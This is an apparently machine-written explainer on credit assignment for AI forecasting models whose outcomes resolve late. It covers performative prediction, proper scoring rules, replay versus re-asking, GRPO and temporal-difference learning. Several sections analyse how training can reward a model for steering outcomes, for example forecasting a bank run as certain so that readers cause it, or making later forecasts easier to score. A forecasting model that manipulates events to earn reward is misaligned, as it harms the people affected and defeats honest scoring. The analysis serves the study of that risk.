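# Late-resolving outcomes and the credit they give to earlier AI forecasts

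## What is resolution delay, and why does it matter when forecasts can change outcomes?

Resolution delay is the time between a forecast and the point when its outcome is known and the forecast can be scored. A forecast of tomorrow's temperature resolves in a day, while a forecast that a bank will fail within a year can take the whole year. Much can happen to the bank in that time, some of it because of the forecast. The delay matters most for AI systems that learn from their own track record, because they can't learn from a forecast until its outcome is known.

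Suppose that on 1 March a newspaper publishes its AI system's estimate that a bank has a 70% chance of failing within twelve months. Some depositors read it and move their savings. Other lenders charge the bank higher interest or stop lending to it. To repay depositors and lenders, the bank sells assets at a loss, and by summer it is weaker than it was in February. It fails on 1 December. Forecasters would say the question has now resolved, after a delay of nine months, and the newspaper's engineers can score the forecast.

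Forecasts are usually scored with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The bank failed, so the 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast would have scored 0.01, and if the bank had survived the year, the 70% forecast would have scored 0.49. The calculation does not account for depositors' behavior.

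An outcome-scored forecaster is a model trained using a score for how well its forecasts matched what happened. Turtel and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter language model this way using reinforcement learning, which makes a model's better-rewarded answers more likely. The reward was the negative of the Brier score, and *AlphaBet* (2026) uses the same reward in its main experiments. Both projects used questions that had already resolved, so the engineers didn't have to wait for outcomes. The system in *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does wait. At 20:00 it gives a model questions about the next day, then it looks up the answers at 20:30 the following evening and computes each reward from only the forecast and the outcome.

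Credit assignment means deciding which earlier forecasts or actions a later result should strengthen or weaken. The bank's engineers kept a record of the March forecast so that they could train the model on it once they had the December result, as Han and colleagues do. This training makes the model a little more or less likely to give such an answer again. Assigning credit this way is a problem here because the March forecast helped to produce the December result.

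### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Influence is the causal effect that publishing or acting on a forecast has on the outcome it forecasts. Machine-learning researchers call it performativity, and it works in two directions. A self-fulfilling forecast makes its own outcome more likely. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of a bank whose model rates an applicant as likely to default. The bank charges more interest, and the larger payments push the applicant into default. A self-defeating forecast makes its outcome less likely. If a hospital's model flags a patient as likely to come back soon after discharge, and staff then arrange follow-up care, the patient may never need to return. Hospital forecasts can also be self-fulfilling, since a prognosis of death may lead doctors to withdraw treatment, after which the patient dies.

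The subject of a forecast also doesn't determine whether the forecast makes the outcome more or less likely. The newspaper's 70% forecast could have prompted a regulator to save the bank with an emergency loan.

*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the worry that forecasts can change outcomes to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any economic forecast with enough authority and reach would change the activity it described. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani distinguished public predictions, which may affect outcomes, from private ones, which do not.

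It is hard to measure how strongly forecasts influence outcomes, because a well-informed forecast and a self-fulfilling one both match the outcome. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* describes a 1968 study that avoided this problem by making predictions at random. Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson gave every child in an elementary school an intelligence test and told the teachers that it could predict intellectual "blooming". They then picked about 20% of the children at random and told the teachers that these children would bloom in the next eight months. When all the children were retested eight months later, the named children had gained significantly more IQ than the others. The prediction held no information about the children, so the extra gain had to come from what the teachers did with it. However, the study covered only one school and relied on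 deliberate deception, and ordinary forecasts don't have a control group.

A forecast can also change what gets recorded as the outcome. When software predicts that a neighbourhood will have a lot of crime, the police send more patrols there and record more crime than they otherwise would have, whether or not people commit more. This matters for an outcome-scored forecaster too, because its score uses the recorded outcome.

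### Why a proper scoring rule stops working

A scoring rule is strictly proper when a forecaster can get the best expected score only by reporting the probability she believes. The Brier score is one example. But such a rule is guaranteed to reward honesty only if the forecast cannot affect the event, because the guarantee assumes that the event's probability is fixed.

The algebra is short. If the true probability is q and the forecast is p, the expected Brier score is

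(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term is zero when the forecast is accurate. The second term measures how uncertain the event is, and the forecaster can't change it if q is fixed. But if q depends on p, the forecaster can also lower the loss by pushing the event towards a near-certain yes or no. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning, the ordinary way of lowering the loss.

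Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. A newspaper's AI forecasts a bank run, readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money, and a made-up formula gives the resulting probability of a run. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each still be accurate after publication. Their expected Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09. The best expected score, 0.054, comes from forecasting a run as certain, which makes its true probability 94.6%. The best-scoring forecast is therefore off by more than five points and nearly guarantees a run, although a forecast of 10% would have been accurate and left the bank with only a 10% risk.

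Their general results are less clear-cut but support the same conclusion. They show that under every strictly proper scoring rule, the best-scoring report is inaccurate in some cases. Under fairly mild assumptions about how outcomes respond to forecasts, it is almost never accurate. In simulations with simple linear responses, errors above 5 to 10 points were common. For yes/no questions, they constructed scoring rules that keep the error as small as desired if the forecast's influence on the outcome has a known limit. They consider these rules impractical because accuracy matters enormously more at some probabilities than at others. No such rule exists for questions with three or more possible outcomes.

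Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, reached a similar conclusion from two models of how forecasts influence outcomes. In the first, the event's probability moves towards the forecast, as when people who expect inflation buy early and so cause it. The forecaster therefore scores best by exaggerating the forecast away from 50%. In the second, an extreme forecast makes the event less predictable, as when voters stay at home because they hear that their candidate is sure to win, so the forecaster does better to move the forecast towards 50%.

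The gain can be very small, though. Suppose an event would have a 60% chance without a published forecast, and publishing one moves that chance a fifth of the way towards the forecast. By Chan's formula, with no penalty for misreporting, the forecast with the best expected Brier score is 63.3%. It scores 0.2393, against 0.2400 for the honest answer of 60%. It is unclear whether training would pick up a difference that small.

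### Rewarding influence without detecting it

A training system can reward a forecast's influence on the outcome without detecting it. A language model samples its answers, so it may give a 70% chance of a run on one occasion and 90% on another when asked similar questions about similar banks. Suppose the newspaper publishes all these answers and readers respond as in the formula of Oesterheld and colleagues. A run then follows a 70% forecast 71.8% of the time and a 90% forecast 90% of the time. The average Brier scores are 0.203 and 0.09, and lower is better, so reinforcement learning makes the 90% answer more common.

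Now suppose that nobody acts on the forecasts and runs happen 71.8% of the time whatever the model's answer. The 90% forecasts would average 0.236, worse than the 0.203 for the 70% forecasts, so training would favour 70%. The reward formula and training code are the same in both cases, and the only difference is whether anyone acted on the forecasts.

This requires engineers to reward the same forecast that people acted on. Training on questions that resolved long ago, as in *AlphaBet*, removes this link because the model's answers can't change what has already happened. Live training of the kind Han and colleagues built keeps the link wherever readers act on the forecasts. For many of their questions, such as one about the highest temperature in Dallas on 18 April, no forecast will change the outcome, but forecasts about prices, votes or banks can affect what happens. In their survey of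 the field, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) still list methods for handling feedback between deployed forecasts and their outcomes as future work.

### How long the waits are

Delays are best documented in advertising because advertisers train models to predict whether someone who clicks an ad will buy (a "conversion"), and some people buy weeks later. Gao and Yang (2022), in *Multi-Head Online Learning for Delayed Feedback Modeling*, found in data from the advertising company Criteo that a little under 59% of conversions came on the first day, with the rest spread evenly over a long period. Badanidiyuru and colleagues (2021), in *Handling many conversions per click in modeling delayed feedback*, report that advertisers choose how long to keep counting conversions, from 2 hours to 90 days.

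Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System, which ran from 2012 to 2023, made forecasts that took years to resolve. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the system estimated each pupil's probability of graduating on time. *Identifying At-Risk K-12 Students in Multimodal Online Environments* (2020) reports that these pupils were in grades six to nine, years before they were due to graduate.

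| Forecast | Typical delay | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purchase after an ad click | Often within a day, up to 30 days or more | Gao and Yang; Badanidiyuru and colleagues |
| Next-day question | 24.5 hours | Han and colleagues |
| Election result | Days to months | The date of the vote |
| Loan default | Any time up to the end of the loan | The loan's term |
| On-time school graduation | Roughly 3 to 7 years | Grades as given in *Identifying At-Risk K-12 Students in Multimodal Online Environments*, counted to the end of grade twelve |
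| Forecasts over several years, such as climate | Years to decades | The forecast's own horizon; Fybish and Susnjak cite climate forecasts as a case of influence through policy |

Even a one-month delay makes it awkward to train on fresh data. In *MTL-MHOL*, Tejera Vicente, Hagen and colleagues (2026) had one month of Criteo records and a 30-day window for conversions. They cut the window to 12 days because otherwise almost none of their cases would have resolved in time to train an ordinary model.

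### What can happen to the credit during the wait

In the bank example, the forecast's influence may fade or grow between March and December. It may fade because a depositor who panics in March has calmed down by June, or grow because a bank that has lost its lenders gets weaker every month. Fybish and Susnjak note that the effects of a feedback loop may become visible only after a model has been in use for some time.

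Some outcomes are also known sooner than others. If the newspaper forecast in March whether each of fifty banks would survive the year, a failure would be known on the day it happened but a survival only at the end of the year, so the first results would all be failures. Advertisers face the same problem. *TWICE* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) describes how a click without a purchase may come from someone who will never buy or from someone who will buy next week, and at first nobody can tell which.

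While a forecast is waiting to resolve, engineers replace the model that made it with updated versions. Han and colleagues run their training loop every day, so at that pace the result of a year-long forecast would reach a model about 365 updates after the one that made it. Li and colleagues update their model every hour.

Other events also affect the outcome. Whether the bank survives can depend on the central bank raising interest rates, a buyer appearing, or an auditor finding a shortfall in the accounts, and the Brier score is the same whichever of these decided it. A longer wait leaves more time for such events, and people often keep no record that would help separate their effects afterwards. Wisconsin's education department said its dropout predictions could lead schools to step in and keep pupils from leaving, so it hoped the predictions would be self-defeating. But it gave schools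 no guidelines on how to act on the scores, and nobody systematically collected data on what the schools did in response.

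## How is a late outcome credited to an earlier forecast?

To train on the March forecast in December, the newspaper's engineers need a record of what the model wrote in March and a rule for updating the model based on the result. Han and colleagues describe an example of both in FutureWorld, their system for next-day forecasts.

### From the question to the update

Each evening, FutureWorld gives a model 500 yes/no questions whose answers should be known the next day. The software gathers about 2,000 suitable questions a day, groups similar ones and draws one from each group so that a few popular subjects don't fill the list.

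The model must run at least one web search before it gives a probability. It makes four attempts at each question, and the attempts can use different searches and give different probabilities. The software saves each attempt to disk, including the question, the searches, their results and the final response. This record stays the same even if the model changes before the outcome arrives.

The following evening the software looks up the outcomes and drops any question whose outcome it can't find. It matches each remaining outcome to the four stored answers and rewards each answer with its negative Brier score. An answer with no valid probability gets −1, the worst possible reward.

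In the last step, FutureWorld updates the model using group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that compares several answers to the same question. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. Training then makes the model more likely to produce answers with a positive difference, along with the reasoning and searches that led to them, and less likely to produce those with a negative difference. The search results get no credit because the model didn't write them.

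Suppose the four stored answers to one question are 50%, 60%, 70% and 90%.

| Stored answer | Reward if the event happens | Compared with the average | Reward if it doesn't | Compared with the average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | −0.25 | −0.12 | −0.25 | +0.23 |
| 60% | −0.16 | −0.03 | −0.36 | +0.12 |
| 70% | −0.09 | +0.04 | −0.49 | −0.01 |
| 90% | −0.01 | +0.12 | −0.81 | −0.33 |

A single outcome can easily reinforce a bad forecast. If an event had a 60% chance and happened, a forecast of 90% still scores best. This evens out over many questions, because the 90% forecast loses much more when the event doesn't happen than it gains when it does. It gains on average only if such events happen more than 74% of the time.

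Standard GRPO also divides each difference by the spread of the group's rewards, which upsets this balance. The spread is 0.09 when the event happens and 0.21 when it doesn't, so dividing makes the 90% answer's gain about eleven times larger but its penalty only about five times larger. The 90% answer then gains on average whenever the event happens more than 54% of the time. *AlphaBet* includes a general proof that dividing by the spread can shift the probability that training favours. In its test with GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters, the division made the Brier scores steadily worse during training, mostly because the forecasts became too extreme. The model still picked the right outcome about as often as before. This error in credit can occur even when no forecast influences anything.

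Han and colleagues trained three small open models, with roughly 3, 4 and 8 billion parameters, for eight days. They saved a copy of each model after each day's training, then tested all the copies on the same next-day questions. Accuracy, meaning how often the model put the probability on the correct side of 50%, generally rose with each day of training. The Brier score fell, as did calibration error, which measures whether events forecast at 70% happen about 70% of the time. In a separate four-day run with the smallest model, training on more questions per day generally gave better results.

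These gains come from a short training run and a single day of test questions, and some of them may reflect better formatting. In a separate test on fairly simple questions, in formats that the training hadn't used, the smallest model scored 0 before training because it mostly ignored the required answer format. The main test counted a badly formatted answer as a 50% forecast, so a model could look like a better forecaster after learning only to write its probability in the required format.

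### Replay, label-only training and re-asking

FutureWorld replays stored forecasts, training the model on the answer it gave before anyone knew the outcome. There are two other ways to use a late outcome, and they treat influence differently.

Label-only training ignores the earlier forecast. Engineers give the model the question and the outcome, and training moves its predicted probability towards what happened. Models that predict whether an ad click will lead to a purchase generally learn this way, from the details of the click and whether the person bought.

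Re-asking means giving the current model the resolved question, hiding everything published after a chosen date, and scoring the new answer. It can use the same rewards and training method as replay, in which case the only difference is that the model answers after the event.

Replay is the only method that can credit a forecast for its influence, and it can do so only if somebody acted on the forecast before the outcome. Label-only training has no forecast to credit, and re-asking scores a new answer that came too late to affect anything.

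However, label-only training and re-asking can still pick up the effects of earlier forecasts. Oesterheld and colleagues use a made-up formula for how readers respond to a forecast of a bank run. If a newspaper publishes 70% for many similar banks, runs follow 71.8% of the time, and label-only training on enough of these cases moves the model's forecast to 71.8%. If the newspaper keeps publishing the new forecast and retraining, the forecast rises to 73.8%, then 75.9%, and eventually 90%, where it is accurate and stops rising. The training never credits a forecast for causing a run, but the published forecasts help raise the rate of runs from 71.8% to 90%. If the newspaper had started at 50%, the forecasts would have fallen towards 10%.

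If the newspaper publishes every answer, each about a different bank, and training favours the answers with the best average scores, replay pushes the model's forecast past 90% to 100%, which scores best under this formula. The forecast was already accurate at 90%, so the last ten percentage points come from rewarding influence.

The same problem arises in re-asking if the newspaper keeps publishing forecasts between rounds of training. The evidence that predates the hidden outcome may include news stories about the newspaper's own forecast. A model that learns to repeat such forecasts will score well wherever they were self-fulfilling, even though its new answer did not affect the outcome.

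### Which answers training compares

Influence gets much less credit if the answers in a comparison share one outcome, as they do in FutureWorld. When each answer was about a separate bank, the 90% answers scored 0.113 lower on average than the 70% answers, and lower scores are better. If the model instead gives both answers about the same bank, and the newspaper flips a coin to decide which one to print, both answers are scored on the same outcome.

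| Printed forecast | Chance of a run | Expected score of the 70% answer | Expected score of the 90% answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 71.8% | 0.203 | 0.236 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.130 | 0.090 |
| Average | | 0.166 | 0.163 |

The gap is now less than 0.004. Printing 90% makes the run more predictable, which improves both answers' scores. Subtracting the group's average then removes most of this shared improvement. The remaining difference favors whichever answer the newspaper printed, because readers made that answer come true or nearly true. If the model starts near 70% and its answers differ only slightly, this kind of training should also settle at about 90% instead of going on to 100%.

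Whether replay rewards forecasts for influencing outcomes depends on whether people saw the stored forecasts and whether training compares answers that have separate outcomes. A system that samples one answer per question and compares answers across questions gives full credit for any such influence.

This protection depends on the group comparison. It also doesn't make the published forecasts harmless, because at 90% the newspaper's forecasts are accurate but still help cause runs.

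### What recent systems do

Most of the language-model forecasters of 2025 and 2026 learn by re-asking questions as of a past date. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) built 5,120 training questions from news articles, with forecast dates between July 2024 and January 2025. For each question, the model was given only articles published before the forecast date. A separate language model, without access to the forecasts, used later articles to determine whether the event had happened. This separation matters when a forecast might change what people record as the outcome, because the second model can't be biased towards a forecast it hasn't been given.

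Turtel and colleagues used the log score as the reward, a strictly proper rule that gives a heavy penalty for confident mistakes. On 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, training improved a 32-billion-parameter model's Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179 and reduced its calibration error from 0.218 to 0.104. A model with about seven times as many parameters but without this training had a Brier score of 0.211. Turtel and colleagues describe the outcomes as independent of the model. That is true of their training set, since the events were over before training began, but it wouldn't necessarily be true if people used the model's forecasts.

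Hiding the outcome is harder when the model can search the web. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, trained a model on 2,113 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket and let it search while it answered. Their software blocked prediction-market sites, removed pages and lines dated after the cutoff, and had another language model check each remaining result for hints of the outcome. Training reduced calibration error from 0.185 to 0.128. On 265 test questions, the model nearly tied Claude Opus 4.5 on a version of the Brier score (0.254 against 0.256). Afifi and colleagues also describe a forecaster by Jeen and colleagues (2026), which learned from about 10,000 questions using research that the engineers had collected before training. *AlphaBet* describes another, OpenForecaster, whose makers wrote questions from news articles and used offline search.

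| System | Training questions | Use of the outcome | Could people have seen the scored forecast before the outcome? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* | About 10,000 resolved questions and 100,000 synthetic ones | Re-asking | No |
| OpenForecaster | Questions written from news articles | Re-asking | No |
| Jeen and colleagues | About 10,000 | Re-asking | No |
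| Turtel and colleagues (2026) | 5,120 written from news articles | Re-asking | No |
| Afifi and colleagues | 2,113 from Polymarket | Re-asking | No |
| *AlphaBet* | 1,028 events from Polymarket, at several dates each | Re-asking | No |
| FutureWorld | 500 new questions a day | Replay | Only if someone published it, and the training loop has no such step |

FutureWorld is the only system in the table that trains on forecasts made before the outcome. However, its software writes them to a local disk and reads them back the next evening, and Han and colleagues don't describe showing them to anyone in between. The table includes no system reported to publish its forecasts and later train on them, so we can't tell from it whether training has ever rewarded a language model for influencing events. Turtel and colleagues say they are exploring feedback loops in deployed systems, but they didn't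 evaluate any.

### Several forecasts of one event

Many forecasters return to the same question as news comes in. The newspaper might forecast the bank's failure every month from March to November, so the engineers would have nine forecasts and one outcome.

One way is to score each forecast against the final outcome. If the forecast probability that a bank would fail was 70% in March and 95% in November, and the bank failed in December, the March forecast gets a Brier score of 0.09 and the November forecast gets 0.0025. *AlphaBet* trains its model this way. At each date, the model searches a news archive that stops at that date and then gives its probabilities. The 1,028 training events supply 3,965 forecasts, so one resolved question provides training data from several dates before the outcome.

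To see whether the extra dates helped, the researchers also trained a version on only one date per event, with the same number of answers and updates at each training step. They tested both versions on 230 later events, using a Brier score that adds up the errors across all possible answers. This score can reach 2, so it isn't comparable with the yes/no scores above. Giving every option the same probability scored 0.771. The untrained model scored 0.731, the single-date version 0.668 and the version with several dates 0.626. The benefit of using several dates was largest, at 0.072, for forecasts made more than two weeks before the question closed. It was 0.017 for those made in the last three days.

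The proof in *AlphaBet* about how GRPO treats scores assumes that the answers and the outcome are independent once the question, date and evidence are fixed. Asking the question again satisfies this assumption, but replaying published forecasts might not.

The researchers also tried giving the model a notebook to carry from one date to the next. It did slightly worse with the notebook than without it (0.630 against 0.626). They suggest this may be because each date gets its own reward, so notes made in March get no reward for improving the forecast in June. They leave passing credit between dates to future work.

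If a system published its forecasts, passing credit between dates would increase its reward for influencing the outcome. Suppose the March forecast frightens depositors and makes the bank almost certain to fail, so that every later forecast is easier to get right. With separate rewards, the March forecast earns only its own score. If the engineers instead rewarded it with the total score for all nine forecasts, it would also earn credit for making the other eight easier.

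A model can also make several forecasts within one research session. Afifi and colleagues ask their model to give a probability with each search it runs or page it opens. In one example, the question was whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by 30 June. The model's running estimates were 15%, 12%, 10% and 10%, and then it submitted 20%. The meeting didn't happen, so the submitted forecast got a Brier score of 0.04. The lower estimates would have scored better, but the system scores only the submitted one.

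### Scoring each forecast against the next one

Engineers can also use temporal-difference learning, which compares each forecast with the next one and uses the outcome only for the last forecast. Richard Sutton set out the general method in 1988, in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, with the example of someone who forecasts every day whether it will rain on Saturday. Suppose she says 50% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday. With the usual method, engineers wait until Saturday and then move Monday's forecast towards what happened. Temporal-difference learning raises the forecast for days like Monday as soon as Tuesday's forecast is available, because the later forecast uses newer information about Saturday.

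When a bank forecast takes a year to resolve, training can start after a month, with April's forecast as the target for March's. But if the model forecasts badly in April, March's forecast is trained toward a bad target until real outcomes have corrected the later forecasts. That correction can be slow, because in the simplest version of the method December's result changes only November's forecast. When another bank's case comes along, the improved November forecast can correct October's, and so on back to March.

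Temporal-difference learning also assigns credit differently when something unexpected happens late in the wait. In Sutton's example, a board game player reaches a new position, moves into one that loses 90% of the time, and then happens to win. If we score the new position by the final result, it looks like a winning one. Temporal-difference learning compares it with the bad position that followed and gives it a low value, which is the better estimate.

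The same would happen if a buyer rescued the newspaper's bank in November. Scoring the March forecast against the final outcome would penalize a 70% forecast for missing the rescue. Temporal-difference learning compares the March forecast with the April one, so it assigns most of the error to the last forecast before the rescue.

Sutton tested this in a simulation in which a marker moved left or right at random between five positions until it exited at one end, and the program had to learn the probability of exiting on the right. When the program trained repeatedly on the same small sets of walks until its estimates settled, comparing each prediction with the next gave the most accurate estimates, and training only on the final result gave the least accurate. The simulation is much simpler than forecasting a bank failure, because the marker's current position contains all the information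 relevant to where it will exit.

### Eligibility traces

Eligibility traces allow a compromise between comparing a forecast only with the next one and waiting for the final outcome. Each forecast gets a weight, its trace, which starts at 1 and shrinks every time a new forecast arrives. When the forecast changes from one step to the next, the program adjusts all the earlier forecasts in proportion to their traces. The update rule is

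Δw = α (Pₜ₊₁ − Pₜ) × (∇Pₜ + λ∇Pₜ₋₁ + λ²∇Pₜ₋₂ + …).

Here Pₜ is the forecast at step t, and at the last step Pₜ₊₁ is the outcome. The model's adjustable numbers are w, and ∇Pₜ is how much Pₜ changes when each of them changes. The learning rate α sets the size of each adjustment. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the traces shrink. With λ = 0, each change from Pₜ to Pₜ₊₁ corrects only Pₜ. With λ = 1, the traces don't shrink, and the total adjustment is the same as if the program had waited for the outcome and scored every forecast against it.

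Suppose the program stores one probability for each day of the week, so changing Monday's number doesn't affect Tuesday's. On five days, it forecasts the chance of rain on Saturday, and Saturday turns out to be rainy. The learning rate is 0.1.

| Day | Forecast | Change at the next step, in points | Adjustment with λ = 0 | Adjustment with λ = 0.5 | Adjustment with λ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
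| Monday | 50% | +25 | +2.5 | +2.3 | +5.0 |
| Tuesday | 75% | −15 | −1.5 | −0.4 | +2.5 |
| Wednesday | 60% | +10 | +1.0 | +2.3 | +4.0 |
| Thursday | 70% | +20 | +2.0 | +2.5 | +3.0 |
| Friday | 90% | +10 | +1.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

With λ = 0.5, Monday's trace is 1 when Tuesday's forecast arrives, then 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625. Multiplying the five changes by these traces gives 25 − 7.5 + 2.5 + 2.5 + 0.6, or about 23 points, which the learning rate scales down to a 2.3-point increase in Monday's forecast. Tuesday's forecast rises with λ = 1 but falls with λ = 0, even though it rained, because the forecast dropped on Wednesday.

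Only 0.6 of Monday's 23 points came from seeing the rain itself. With nine monthly forecasts of the bank's failure, March's trace would be 0.004 by the time the December result arrived if λ = 0.5, and 0.43 if λ = 0.9. The trace shrinks with each forecast rather than with time, so if the newspaper forecast every week, the trace with λ = 0.9 would be about 0.02 after the same nine months.

Temporal-difference learning doesn't normally reward a forecast for its influence. Suppose the newspaper publishes a forecast of 70% in March, depositors leave, and the weaker bank gets a forecast of 80% in April. The program moves March's forecast up towards 80%, just as it would if the bank had weakened for some other reason. It treats April's forecast as a fixed target, so March's forecast gets no credit for changing it. Repeated over many banks, these updates can still make forecasts climb as they do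 in label-only training. If engineers instead used the gap between consecutive forecasts as a reward for reinforcement learning, the program could get a better reward by making a forecast that changes the next one, which may be easier than changing what happens to the bank.

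## Does a longer wait weaken the credit?

The newspaper's engineers wait nine months to score their March forecast. The late score may be a noisier guide to the forecast that earned it, the forecast's influence may wear off before the outcome, or the delay may simply slow training down. Confusing these three possibilities makes it easy to assume that a late score counts for little, and that training therefore mostly fails to reward influence on distant outcomes.

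The wait by itself adds little noise, and influence can fade or grow over time. Late scores do slow training, and how much depends mostly on whether the best way of forecasting changes during the wait.

### The noise in one outcome has a ceiling

If the engineers kept the March record, they can compute the same update in December that they would have computed if the bank had failed overnight. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, the update is

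Δw = α (R − R̄) ∇ log π(p).

Here R is the forecast's reward, R̄ is an average reward for comparison, and π(p) is the probability that the model gives the answer p. As before, w stands for the model's adjustable numbers and α for the learning rate. The formula has no date in it. The expected update depends on the forecast and on how likely the event was, so a nine-month wait leaves it unchanged as long as the model is still the same one. (Usually it isn't, and that needs a correction of its own.)

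Engineers can make late rewards count for less. Many reinforcement-learning programs multiply a reward by a discount for every step of delay. With a discount of 0.99 a day, the December score would shrink to about 6% of its size. But this shrinks the rewards for accuracy and influence by the same factor, so the same forecast still scores best. FutureWorld's rewards have no such discount.

A longer wait might still make the update noisier, since more can happen in nine months than overnight, but for a yes/no question this noise is limited. If the event has probability q, the variance of the outcome is q(1 − q), which is never more than 0.25, however long the wait. Tomorrow's rain might have a probability of 95%, which gives a variance of about 0.05. A question about next year might be closer to 50%, with a variance near 0.25, about five times as much. *The Variance of Thought* (Li, 2025) uses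 a general version of this limit, which holds for any reward between 0 and 1.

A longer wait spreads this noise over more events without changing the total. Suppose the bank's true probability of failing is 70% in March. By June, news will have moved it to 90% or 50%, with equal chances, and in December the bank fails or survives. The squared change in June is 0.04 and the average squared change in December is 0.17, which add up to 0.21, or 0.7 × 0.3. If the bank's fate were settled overnight instead, the single change would also have an average square of 0.21.

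The noise is large compared with the difference training has to detect, though. Suppose an event has a 70% chance and the model sometimes answers 60% and sometimes 70%. The 70% answer has a better Brier score by 0.01 on average, but on any one question it does better by 0.07 if the event happens and worse by 0.13 if it doesn't. It takes about 84 resolved questions for the average advantage to be as large as the typical random error in measuring it. That number is the same whether the questions resolve in a day or a year, but with year-long questions the engineers have to wait a year for the answers.

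### Why long horizons are noisy in other kinds of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement-learning researchers often treat delay as a source of noise because the programs they study take many actions and collect many rewards before a task ends. The noise comes from rewards unrelated to the action receiving credit.

Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, isolated this effect in a toy task. At each step, a small network saw a handwritten digit, named it, and got a reward of 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. The digits were independent, so an answer could not affect any later reward. The researchers still had the training algorithm credit each answer with later rewards as well as its own, with a weight that shrank at every step. The horizon length h measured how far this credit reached. With h = 1, an answer got credit only for its own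 reward. They tested horizons up to 256.

They showed that the variance of the update is approximately

Σ + Π(h + 1/h − 2).

Σ is the task's own noise, and Π is the noise from wrongly credited rewards. Neither depends on h. The bracket is proportional to the sum of the squared weights on later rewards, so it is 0 when h = 1 and about 254 when h = 256. In the experiment, the number of digits the network needed to reach 99% accuracy rose almost linearly with h, as the formula predicts. The fit was worse for short horizons and for larger networks. The derivation also assumes that steps are independent, which isn't true of most tasks.

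A forecast credited only with its own score has a horizon of 1 in this sense, even if the score takes a year to arrive. The horizon would be longer if the engineers also credited the forecast with the scores of later forecasts. The reward for a 70% forecast of an event with a 70% chance has a standard deviation of 0.18. Adding the scores of 30 unrelated forecasts of the same kind raises that to about 1, so the engineers would need about 31 times as many questions to measure the reward equally well.

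A single reward at the end can also mix the effects of many steps. *RUDDER*, by Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, gives the example of someone who repairs and sells pocket watches. She wants to know whether repairing a particular brand is profitable, but the profit on each sale also depends on delivery costs, which vary for reasons unrelated to the repair. In one test, a program made a single choice at the start and then moved at random through a branching tree, where every place it visited added something to a final reward. The paper's method learned faster than a program that used only the final total, and its advantage grew with the delay.

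RUDDER trains a network on finished episodes to predict the final reward from the steps so far. Each step then gets the change in that prediction as its reward. If throwing a bowling ball raises the predicted score by 10, the throw gets 10 points immediately. The total reward for an episode doesn't change, so neither does the best strategy. On 52 Atari games, RUDDER learned faster than a standard baseline on 32 and reached a higher final score on 29. The gains were largest where rewards came late. In Bowling, where the reward comes about 200 frames after the first action that matters, RUDDER scored 192 and the baseline scored 56.

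Engineers could also use this method on a series of published forecasts that share a total reward. The AI would then learn faster to do whatever raises that total, including making later forecasts easier to get right.

Li analyzes language models that reason through many steps and get one reward at the end. In the main example, the model makes a series of choices and earns 1 if every choice is right, but any wrong choice ends the attempt with a reward of 0. Suppose the model gets each choice right 90% of the time, and engineers want to estimate the value of one right choice by letting the model finish the task many times. By Li's formula, the signal matches the noise after about 11 runs if one more choice remains, about 190 if ten remain, and about 19,300 if fifty remain.

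The reward in this example stays between 0 and 1, so its noise has the same upper limit as the bank's. Learning gets harder because each early choice has less and less effect on the final result. A forecast's influence on a distant outcome could shrink in the same way.

### Influence that fades before the outcome

Let b be the probability of the event if the forecast has no effect, and let k be the influence strength. A simple model, which Chan also uses, is that publishing a forecast p moves the true probability to

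f = b + k(p − b).

With b = 70% and k = 0.2, a forecast of 80% raises the true probability to 72%, and a forecast of 60% lowers it to 68%. Only a forecast of 70% is accurate after publication.

The expected reward is the negative of the expected Brier score, −(p − f)² − f(1 − f), which simplifies to −p² + 2pf − f. To find out how the reward changes as the forecast rises, differentiate with respect to p:

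2(f − p) + (2p − 1)f′.

f′, which equals k in this model, is how fast the true probability moves with the forecast. The term 2(f − p) pushes the forecast towards the true probability. The term (2p − 1)f′ rewards the forecaster for making the event more predictable. For forecasts above 50%, it's positive whenever a higher forecast makes the event more likely. If an answer comes too late to affect anything, as in re-asking, f′ is 0 and only the first term remains.

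At the accurate forecast, the push towards accuracy is zero and the other term equals (2b − 1)k. When b = 70%, this is 0.4k, so halving the influence halves the pull away from honesty. Setting the whole slope to zero gives the best-scoring forecast,

p* = b + k(b − ½)/(1 − 2k),

as long as k is below ½ and the result lies between 0 and 100%.

Now suppose the influence halves every six months, because readers forget the forecast or newer information replaces it. The table assumes b = 70% and a question about conditions on a single later date, such as whether interest rates will be above 4% that day. The last column shows how many pairs of published forecasts, each with one forecast at 70% and one at the best-scoring value, are needed for the average gain to equal the random error in measuring it.

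| Time from publication to the event | k | Best-scoring forecast | True probability after that forecast | Gain in Brier score over forecasting 70% | Pairs needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Almost none | 0.2 | 76.7% | 71.3% | 0.0027 | 13,000 |
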